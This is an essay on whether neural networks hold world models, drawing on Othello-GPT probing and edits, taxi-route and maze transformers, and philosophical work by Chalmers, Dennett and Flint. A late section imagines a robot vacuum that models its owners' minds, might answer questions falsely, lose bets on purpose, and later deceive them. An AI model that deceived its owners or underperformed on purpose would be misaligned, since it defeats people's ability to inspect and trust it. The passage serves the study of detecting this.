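Because the linear probes did so badly, the 2022 paper concluded that the network encoded the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda and colleagues overturned this conclusion by probing for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of for its colour. A linear probe recovers this almost perfectly. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and the rules are the same for each, so it does not need to track colours and encodes each disc relative to the player about to move.

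The first linear probes failed because a disc's colour depends on ownership and turn in the same way that the lamp depends on its two switches. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move, so a weighted sum of ownership and turn does not predict its colour. A probe with one hidden layer can compute the colour from them, so the nonlinear probe was doing a small part of the calculation itself.

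The linear probe identifies a square's content correctly 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.8 per cent for always guessing the most common content for that square at that stage of the game.

### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses this board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues took a position B and altered the activations until the probe's output was a position B′ that differed in one square. They let the remaining layers run and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves in B′. If B′ had N legal moves, they took the top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12.

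"Emergent World Representations" repeats the experiment with boards that no legal game can reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the more convincing result, because the network can't have learned the right answers for those boards from its training games.

The researchers made their edits by gradient descent, changing the activations in many small steps to make the probe more confident in the new board. Such a search can find changes that affect the output for reasons unrelated to the board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, a simpler edit that is much less likely to work for unrelated reasons. It left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02. Both teams had to edit several layers, probably because later layers can otherwise recover the original board from places the edit didn't reach.

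Nanda and colleagues also found a direction that marks the discs that have just been flipped. When they subtracted it for one disc, the predicted moves shifted towards those for a board where that disc had not flipped, and the errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. This comes closer to the dynamics of the game, since a move changes the board by flipping discs.

The probing experiments show that Othello-GPT represents the state of the board in new games and uses it to choose moves. They are not yet a reconstruction test, because every game follows the same rules, and a decoder's builders could write those rules into the decoder. Testing whether Othello-GPT represents the rules would require networks trained on different versions of Othello, and a decoder that could recover the rules of a version it had never seen.

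Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy using a method that needs no labelled examples, and the board features were very similar across models. The original finding therefore holds for more than one small network, though all seven models learned the same game.

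### Why expert games gave a worse board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on games from Othello tournaments. The claim that learning to play well damages a network's representation of the board is based on this one, but the network was trained to predict experts' moves and was not rewarded for winning. Its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time, and even the nonlinear probe got 9.4 per cent of squares wrong.

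One possible cause is the training task. When players choose at random among the legal moves, the best prediction is the complete list of them, so a mistake about any square that affects legality makes the network's predictions worse. Experts never consider many of the legal moves, so a network trained to predict their play can misjudge squares that affect only those moves and still predict almost as well. Similarly, the rat's arrows don't show walls it never wants to cross.

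Playing well depends on more of the board than the squares that determine whether a move is legal. The researchers changed the encoded content of each square in turn and measured the effect on the network's top prediction. In the network trained on random games, the prediction depended almost entirely on the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on expert games, it also depended on many other squares, so that network's task favored tracking more of the board.

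I think the amount of data is the more likely cause. The expert network trained on about 112,000 games, and the other on 20 million. A network that still makes an illegal prediction one time in twenty probably hasn't finished learning the rules. The 2022 paper doesn't separate the two causes, but training a third network on 112,000 random games would help. If probes recovered the board equally poorly from that network, the smaller dataset would be enough to explain the difference. Without that comparison, the expert network offers little support for Gwern's prediction that an agent trained to win will lose its model of the board.

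### A board computed by local rules

The probes and edits don't show how Othello-GPT works out the board from the moves. A 2024 LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argued that it uses many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. One rule might cover only what happens to B4 when someone plays on A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. A person would instead apply one general rule about trapped lines to every square and direction. If the post is right, a network can produce an accurate board without containing the rules of Othello in any compact form.

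Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the network takes shortcuts. From about the thirtieth move, it often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes first recovered the whole board. They suggest that simpler calculations may be enough late in the game, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded by the player's own discs. But when they edited the network's representation of the board in the second half of the game, the predictions still followed the edit, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11. They concluded that the network probably contains several circuits working in parallel.

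The local-rules argument has good replies, at least when it is used to deny that Othello-GPT represents the board. A transformer with eight layers can't replay a game of up to 60 moves one at a time, since it would need about one layer per move. It has to calculate many flips in parallel, so we should expect specialised parts whatever else it has learned. The reconstruction test also doesn't depend on how a network works out the board state. A board assembled from many local rules can be accurate, and the edits show that the later layers use it.

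Local rules matter for predicting how the model behaves in unusual games. A general rule covers every arrangement of discs, but a collection of special cases may have gaps for arrangements that were rare in the training games. The edits to unreachable boards can't show whether such gaps exist, because they bypass the step from moves to board, where the post locates the local rules. They show only that the later step, from board to legal moves, works in unfamiliar positions.

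### A street map with impossible roads

Vafa and colleagues looked for a world model in a network's outputs and didn't find one. They turned records of New York taxi journeys into lists of directions through Manhattan, which in their data has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. They trained some transformers on shortest routes and others on random walks to predict each next turn. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal.

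"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses a variant of the game Connect 4 to show why making legal moves is little proof that a program represents the board. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the whole board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full, so a program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Telling two boards apart may require looking at long sequences of moves, because the next move alone will usually be legal in both.

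Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. Their *compression* test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection. Their *distinction* test uses two routes that end at different intersections and checks whether the network accepts the continuations that are possible from one intersection but not the other. They also drew the street map implied by the network's routes and found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. They concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map".

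A 2025 follow-up by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, applied a similar idea to physics. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' paths accurately, then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. If what it had learned from the orbits was organised around Newton's laws, it should have learned to predict the forces easily. But its predicted forces didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and formulas fitted to them differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

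This method tests what a network readily learns next, not what its activations contain, so a probe might still recover the forces from the original network, given enough examples. The experiment does show that a network can predict the state accurately even when it cannot easily use the general law behind those predictions.

### The map inside the taxi model

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the most accurate of these taxi models, which was trained on random walks, and found a good street map in its activations. For each intersection, they compared the average activations when the taxi was there with the average when it wasn't. This gave them one direction per intersection, which they used as a simple decoder. On new data, the decoder identified 99.6 per cent of the intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

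The transition function of a street map specifies which turns are possible at each intersection and where they lead. The direction for an intersection revealed its exact set of legal moves in 99.4 per cent of cases. To recover where the moves lead, the researchers trained one linear probe for each type of move on some of the intersections and tested it on others. These probes identified the correct next intersection for 89.2 per cent of legal moves.

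Holding out intersections is a partial substitute for holding out whole cities. The decoder couldn't store the answers for the held-out part of Manhattan, but the regular street grid may have made them easier to recover. The directions also encode where intersections lie relative to one another, so a probe for "north" might find the right neighbour partly by shifting every position by a similar amount. A network trained on several cities with irregular streets would provide a harder test.

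The interventions give more direct evidence, though its strength varies. In one, the researchers changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the goal and checked whether the model's next move would reach the goal from there. An intersection counted as a success if this worked in at least one suitable situation, and 99.3 per cent of those tested did. In another, they inserted the direction for an intersection, supplied a move, and measured which intersection's signal grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. This second experiment bears on whether the network itself works out where a move leads, and its result is good but far from perfect.

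Beckmann and colleagues also ruled out that the model just keeps a list of moves, as the rat's recorder does. When they erased its record of past positions, they decoded its current intersection less accurately, but erasing the past moves did not have this effect. The model therefore carries its position forward as it travels.

The model's routes implied impossible streets because it can mistake one intersection for another. It packs 4,516 intersection directions into a small part of its activations, an arrangement called *superposition*, so the directions overlap. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees. At that angle, the neighbour registers about two-thirds as strongly as the true intersection, even without noise. The true intersection usually still has the strongest signal, but if that signal weakens or noise increases, a wrong intersection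 can register more strongly. The model then makes a turn that would be legal at the wrong intersection but is impossible where the taxi is.

The tests by Vafa and colleagues create these conditions. Their rides had a median of 32 moves to the goal, compared with 9 in training. The model reached its goal on 81 per cent of these rides and made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent. The reconstructed map combines the illegal moves from many rides, so occasional errors are enough to fill it with false streets. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the true signal or removed the noise, most illegal moves became much less likely.

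They reached a similar conclusion about the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, the activations at the end of both routes showed the correct shared intersection, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. Moving the goal farther away while keeping the routes fixed cut the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167. The score apparently measured how hard the rest of the ride was, though it was meant to measure whether the model recognised that two routes had met.

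Beckmann and colleagues show that we can't infer from this model's bad routes that its internal map is incoherent. The original measurements still hold. The model fails on long routes and detours, and the accuracy of its map doesn't help someone who needs directions around a closed street.

### The experiments compared

The table sets out what each experiment recovered and how.

| Experiment | What it recovered | From what | Decoder | Environments | Evidence of use |
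|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wijmans and colleagues | Floor plan near the path | Memory at the end of a run | Network with several layers | Many buildings, with new ones for the test | Indirect: a second agent used the copied memory |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | All the walls of a maze | Activations at one token | Linear | Many random mazes, stated in the input | None |
| Spies and colleagues | Single connections | Activations after the first layer | Sparse autoencoder and decision trees | Many random mazes, stated in the input | Added connections changed routes |
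| Li, Hopkins and colleagues | Othello board | Activations | One hidden layer | One game, with held-out positions | Edited boards changed moves |
| Nanda and colleagues | Othello board and flipped discs | Activations | Linear | One game, with held-out games | Edited boards changed moves |
| Vafa and colleagues | Incoherent street map | Outputs only | Map drawn from routes | One city | Not applicable |
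| Beckmann and colleagues | Accurate street map | Activations | Averages and linear probes | One city, with held-out rides and intersections | Edited positions changed moves |

Only the blind agents had to discover each new layout. Their maps are the least accurate in the table, and the evidence that the agents use them to navigate is indirect. The best evidence that a network uses its representation comes from Othello and the taxi model, each of which involved only one environment. No experiment in the table both finds accurate representations of several unseen environments that the network had to explore and directly edits that same network.

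Researchers could probably train a blind agent in many buildings, find the part of its memory that encodes a doorway, and edit that memory so the doorway is encoded as closed while the real one stays open. If the agent then took a longer route to avoid the doorway, in buildings new to both the agent and the decoder, the result would satisfy both the reconstruction test and the requirement that the agent use what it encodes.

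### When probes and behaviour disagree

A probe can succeed even when the model acts poorly, because acting well requires more than the information the probe recovers. Besides its street map, the taxi model uses an internal compass that encodes the direction of the goal. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the compass, the model's moves stayed legal but it rarely reached distant goals. A probe for intersections alone would not detect that failure.

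Small errors also add up over a long task. If a network makes an illegal move one time in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will make at least one illegal move in about 9 per cent of 90-move rides. A probe that is 99 per cent accurate on single positions can't detect a weakness of that size.

A policy can behave well even when a probe fails, for at least two possible reasons. Researchers may be probing for the wrong feature, as with black and white discs in Othello, or the task may not require the information, as in the tall version of Connect 4.

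The taxi model can also behave correctly for a partly wrong reason. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so when the model represents one intersection as another, its next turn is often still legal. The later study by Vafa, Chang and colleagues likewise found that such networks tend to group situations that allow the same next moves. A probe for the current intersection would catch these errors, which would be missed by checking only whether the next turn is legal.

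To trace a failure, researchers need to run the probe under the same changed conditions in which the behaviour breaks down. If the decoded state is wrong when the behaviour fails, the network probably no longer represents its environment correctly. If the decoded state is right, the fault probably lies in how later layers use it. A decoder that reports only the strongest signal can still miss part of the problem. In about a quarter of the taxi model's illegal moves on long routes, the correct intersection still had the strongest signal, so a probe would have scored the model as correct. The illegal turn came almost entirely from weaker signals for other intersections, which together were strong enough to change the model's choice.

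## How much of the dispute is about words

The two studies of the taxi model reported compatible measurements, but one concluded that the network was far from recovering the street map and the other found a good map inside it. People who agree about the measurements and still draw opposite conclusions may mean different things by the same word.

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a term means. He retells a case from the philosopher William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means passing to the north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Anyone who knows how both of them moved has nothing left to learn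 except how people use "go round".

One exchange in the comments on Flint's first essay comes close to this. A commenter called duck_master argued that mutual information is the right definition of knowledge about the world, so the orbiting rock does know about human affairs. Flint agreed that someone could extract such information from the rock, but he wanted a word for information that is also ready for action, and admitted that he might be stretching "knowledge". Once we drop that word, they agree that the rock holds the information and can't act on it.

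### The maze network without the disputed words

Chalmers proposes a *method of elimination* for finding out whether a dispute is verbal. We ban the disputed term and its synonyms, then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about and that would settle at least part of the original dispute. If there is none, the dispute was probably verbal.

Suppose Nina and Karl argue about a transformer that solves mazes supplied as text. Nina says that it represents the maze, and Karl denies it. We ban "represent" and "world model", along with substitutes such as "encode", "map" and "know". They can still discuss these claims:

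- A linear probe can recover all the walls of a new maze from the activations at one token. Ivanitskiy and colleagues showed this for their best network, so Nina and Karl have no reason to disagree.
- If researchers switch on the feature for a passage that isn't there, the network plans a route as if it were. Spies and colleagues found that this works for some passages and not for others. Before that experiment, Nina and Karl could have made different predictions about it.
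- When the network's route goes through a wall, its activations show an open passage there. Karl might expect them to show the wall correctly and the later layers to ignore it. The published probes and edits don't settle this.
- If the target moved while the network was halfway along its route, it would change course sensibly. This is also open.

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues list similar open questions in *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, a short summary of their project. They ask whether the structures they found play a causal role, whether one can intervene to make the network obey constraints better, and whether one can retarget it to different goals. Neither "representations" nor "world models" appears in these questions, although the summary has the first term in its title and the second in a heading.

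If Nina and Karl agreed on all such claims, they might still ask whether the network *really* represents the maze. Chalmers suggests splitting the word with subscripts. Let "represents₁" mean that a simple decoder can recover the walls, and "represents₂" mean that the recovered walls also steer the route. Nina may have meant the first and Karl the second. Chalmers thinks the only question left is then how people use "represents", which no experiment on the network could answer. He would rather ask what job we want representation to do and which properties can do it. He makes the same suggestion about Millikan's theory, which she presents as an account of what meaning is by nature. He thinks her case would be stronger if she claimed only that the property she describes explains what meaning was supposed to explain.

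The method has one acknowledged exception. If a word expresses a very basic concept, banning it may leave people unable to state a real disagreement. We seem able to describe a network's mistake about a wall adequately without the word "representation". We can say that its activations are the ones it normally has when a passage is open, and that it moves accordingly, although the passage is closed. So the need to describe such mistakes doesn't appear to make representation an exception.

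Researchers can also agree only in words. Two of them may both say that a network has a world model when one means that it represents the current state and the other means that it represents the transition function. They may not discover that they disagree until someone tests whether the network can predict the result of a move.

### Patterns and interpreters

The dispute over whether representation depends on an interpreter is less clearly just about words. The best-known account on which it does is Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981). Taking the *intentional stance* towards something means treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will do what serves those wants. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the fullest sense. We can choose whether to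 take the stance, but whether its predictions succeed is an objective fact.

One could take the intentional stance towards a lectern by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett dismisses the interpretation because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs to fit. A decoder that prints the same floor plan whatever its input has the same fault.

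Dennett's treatment of the thermostat comes closer to the full reconstruction test. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states have little claim to be about temperature. If engineers gave it a camera that can recognise shivering people, some facts about geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel, it would work in fewer environments with each addition. Eventually each of its states suits only a very specific environment, and moving it to another environment changes its state. Dennett says this is when people speak of a representation of the environment in the system. A decoder that works in many environments needs this too, since it can't tell two environments apart if they leave the system in the same state. But Dennett also requires a representation to help regulate behaviour, which the reconstruction test doesn't.

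He borrows an analogy from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The more enciphered text someone has, the less likely two unrelated decipherings are to both make sense of it. More environments reduce the number of accidental decoders in the same way. Suppose a million decoders each guess at random among the 431 grid layouts. About 2,320 of them would guess the first new layout correctly, and about five of those would also guess the second. The chance that any of them would also guess the third is only about one in 80.

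Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more precise criterion. A pattern exists in data if there is a description of the data shorter than a dot-by-dot listing, whether or not anyone has found it. His examples are six 900-dot pictures, most showing black bars with some random noise. Dennett doesn't allow naming the pictures A to F and sending just a letter, because a naming scheme has to be general, and one that covers every possible picture needs 900 bits per name. The same reasoning rules out a serial number that selects one of eight stored floor plans.

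A short description need not mention beliefs, however. A few lines about keeping right are enough to generate every move of the wall-following rat in all 431 layouts. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a further condition, that a belief should group behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. Its example is an animal that seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs, which may have nothing in common except that the animal does what it thinks will get it food. By this standard, we don't need beliefs to explain the wall follower, but the rat that explores, remembers and plans a route is a reasonable candidate for having them.

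Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes, and that Dennett avoids explaining how beliefs relate to the underlying physical workings. Dennett does at least separate two claims. He is certain that behaviour has a pattern which talk of beliefs captures, but he leaves open whether a roughly matching pattern inside the brain produces the behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs would not be real unless the second claim were true.

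This disagreement is about facts, and the maze experiments are relevant to it. Dennett points out that a program could produce the bars in his example by printing sharp edges and adding noise, or by scattering dots loosely and sharpening the result. The pictures would look much the same, and he thinks it can be reasonable to ignore the difference in how they were made. But someone who wants to edit a network can't ignore that kind of difference. One network might hold a clean set of walls in its activations, while another combines hundreds of local rules that together look like knowledge of the walls. Even if both took the same routes, changing one feature might make only the first act as if a passage had opened.

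Dennett claims that two rival patterns can be equally real. In his example, two observers attribute different beliefs to the same person, and each predicts her well enough to make money from bets, though they sometimes bet against each other. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which beliefs she really has. Two decoders could be in a similar position if each draws one wall wrongly in every maze, but not the same wall. Both would pass a test that allows one mistake. Comparing their drawings with the true maze shows where each decoder errs, but not which drawing better matches the representation the network acts on. Interventions could narrow down the candidates, but Dennett's argument doesn't guarantee that only one would always remain.

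### Frames, an artefact and a rock

In the discussion of Flint's essay, Chris Leong argued that we can say a collection of particles represents something only within an interpretative frame, a way of reading it, but that we could look for the simplest frame that works. Charlie Steiner made the related point that when observers talk about what a system knows, they are using their own model of it as something like an agent. How to apply that model depends on the context and the observer's perspective.

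Leong's proposal needs several environments to give sensible results. Suppose a floor plan takes 10,000 bits and a general decoder, which can read any robot's memory, takes 50,000. For a single flat, the simplest frame stores the plan itself instead of reading it from the robot's memory. Storing the plans takes 80,000 bits for eight flats and 10 million for a thousand, while the general decoder stays the same length. The general decoder is then the simpler frame, so the choice is no longer a matter of taste. Millhouse similarly argues in *Really Real Patterns* that when something instantiates a pattern well, a short program can compute our interpretation of it.

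The demand for one decoder doesn't remove the observer's perspective, as Steiner could point out. Researchers still choose the family of environments, the error measure and the features to look for, much as the observer in Virgo and colleagues' theorem chooses the agent's goal. But they don't control the result, and it can show that they chose badly. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* describes a transformer trained on worked solutions to Sudoku puzzles. A human analyst would expect it to store the board cell by cell, but experiments showed that it organises the information by the rows, columns and boxes that the rules constrain.

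Flint gave Leong a realist reply. He imagined an alien artefact landing on Earth, inscribed with deep facts about the structure of the universe in a form any intelligent species could decode. He asked whether there was really no objective difference between this artefact and an ordinary rock from space.

Requiring one decoder to work across many environments doesn't by itself distinguish an artefact inscribed with the laws of physics from a rock. To apply the requirement, we would have to imagine universes with different laws. If aliens in each universe inscribed its laws in the same notation, one decoder could read all the artefacts. But the rocks would differ too, because the laws determine how atoms bond, and a powerful enough decoder might work out the laws from the rocks. We can distinguish the artefact from the rock only if we limit the decoder's computation.

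The artefact also allows many decoders, built by species that have never met, to arrive at the same picture of one environment. The reconstruction test doesn't measure this property, since it requires one decoder to work in many environments. The property gives a clear meaning to the claim that the artefact carries content whoever is looking, and that claim could be true even if nobody ever looked. Leong could accept all of this, since the artefact has a simple frame and the rock doesn't. Flint granted that knowledge exists relative to a goal. Whether we then call the content a property of the artefact or a relation between the artefact and its possible readers seems mostly verbal.

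They also left open a question that isn't about words. Leong had suggested measuring knowledge by the length of the shortest program that produces a string. Flint observed that a random string and a statement of the laws of physics would both score high, but only the laws would give a reader power over the environment, and he asked why. Leong gave part of an answer in the same comment, where he also proposed giving a string points for how much of a stream of observations it lets someone predict. The laws of physics help predict almost any stream, while a random string predicts nothing beyond itself. Applying this to a trained network would require choosing which streams matter, and that choice again depends on the goals.

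### What each sense predicts

The senses of "represent" differ in what they allow us to expect from a system. The table shows what follows from each finding.

| Finding | Can an inspector read out the environment? | Will editing the state redirect the system? | Will it cope with a new goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple decoder recovers the environment from the internals | Yes | Not implied | Not implied |
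| Relations among internal states match relations in the environment | Often, even for states the decoder hasn't met | Not implied | Not implied |
| The system's choices depend on the state as its content predicts | Only with a decoder that can read the code | Yes | Only if it can use the state for that goal |
| The system can simulate moves it hasn't made | Not implied | Yes, if it plans with the edited part | Probably, if it can search for that goal |
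| The intentional stance predicts its behaviour | Not implied | Not implied | Yes, if the stance has worked for similar goals |

The rat with a fixed list of arrows for layout A shows why the choice of definition matters. A decoder recovers nine of the twelve boundaries from the list, and changing an arrow changes the rat's move in that cell. So the list meets the criterion in the first row, and also the one in the third if we treat it as a store of moves. But if the food moves to cell 4, the rat still goes to cell 9. The exploring rat, which plans with a map, would find the food if it could take the new goal as input. So even if we say that both rats represent the maze, we can't conclude that both would adapt.

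### A robot that has not acted on what it knows

For some purposes, evidence from how a policy behaves under a new goal may come too late. If Flint found that his robot vacuum cleaner had built a model of human psychology, he might switch it off even if it had never acted on that model.

The commenter duck_master proposed finding out what an agent knows by asking it questions or offering it bets. Flint thought this was a good method where it is available, but not for a robot that might answer falsely and lose bets on purpose. He wanted a definition that applies directly to the agent's internals, but admitted that this may be impossible.

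In Chalmers's terms, Flint has given the word a job, which is to pick out robots that can manipulate their owners before any of them does so. Recoverability by an unrestricted decoder does this job badly because it also picks out robots that have only recorded videos of people. A definition that requires actual use picks out a robot only after it has acted.

The intentional stance has a different problem. A follower of Dennett could say that the robot already has beliefs about its owner's mind, because its later deception belongs to the same pattern as its present good conduct. Even if that is right, an observer who has seen only the good conduct can't discern the pattern, and the simplest interpretation would be that the robot wants clean floors. Flint needs something closer to information that a limited decoder can read and that the robot would act on in some situation. An inspector can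 check for the information by probing, but has to intervene or find the right situation to learn whether the robot would act on it.

An engineer who cares only about clean floors might define knowledge by its effect on cleaning, which would exclude the robot's unused model of psychology. That definition needn't conflict with Flint's, which Flint says may be of no use outside his problem. But the choice of definition doesn't change what is in the robot's memory or what the robot would do with it.

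### Several terms in place of one

Chalmers expects most philosophical terms to have several useful concepts near them, none of which has the best claim to the name. We could adopt the same pluralism here and replace the statement that a network represents a maze with the statements that the walls are *decodable* from its activations, that it *uses* this information to choose a route, or that it can *simulate* moves. We would give each statement with the decoder, the mazes and the intervention that support it.

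The new terms would be longer, and people would dispute their meanings too. They already disagree about whether an unread chart contains information that is "available" for use. Chalmers's answer is to apply the method again to the new word, which works if the parties eventually reach terms they share.

A more serious problem with separate terms is that they could hide a real connection. Training in many environments may tend to produce internal states that are decodable, that the network uses, and that help it adapt. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that the maze became easier to decode as the network got better at solving new mazes, which hints that these properties occur together. The taxi model is evidence against this, since its position is decodable and it uses that position, but it handles detours poorly. If the properties usually occurred together, a single word for all of them would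 be worth keeping, because researchers could infer one from another. To find out, they would need to measure all of them in the same networks.

The comments on a forum essay about truth, *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, show both sides of this choice. One commenter recommended keeping several accounts of truth and using each to check the others' predictions. A reply warned that tools can confuse people when applied outside the area where they work, so a general theory is sometimes useful. The comments also contain both kinds of dispute. One participant guessed that he and another commenter disagreed only about what the phrase "view from nowhere" means. His disagreement with the essay's author was about more than wording. He separated three claims about whether a "God's-eye view of the world" makes sense, and he and the author favoured different ones.

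Sometimes people have to decide what a word covers. Chalmers gives the examples of laws, contracts and promises, where the meaning of a term can have serious consequences. If a contract forbade the sale of any robot vacuum cleaner with "a model of its owner", a court would have to decide whether stored videos count as one. The drafters could avoid this by specifying which facts about the owner must not be recoverable from the robot's memory, and what kind of decoder an inspector may use to look for them.
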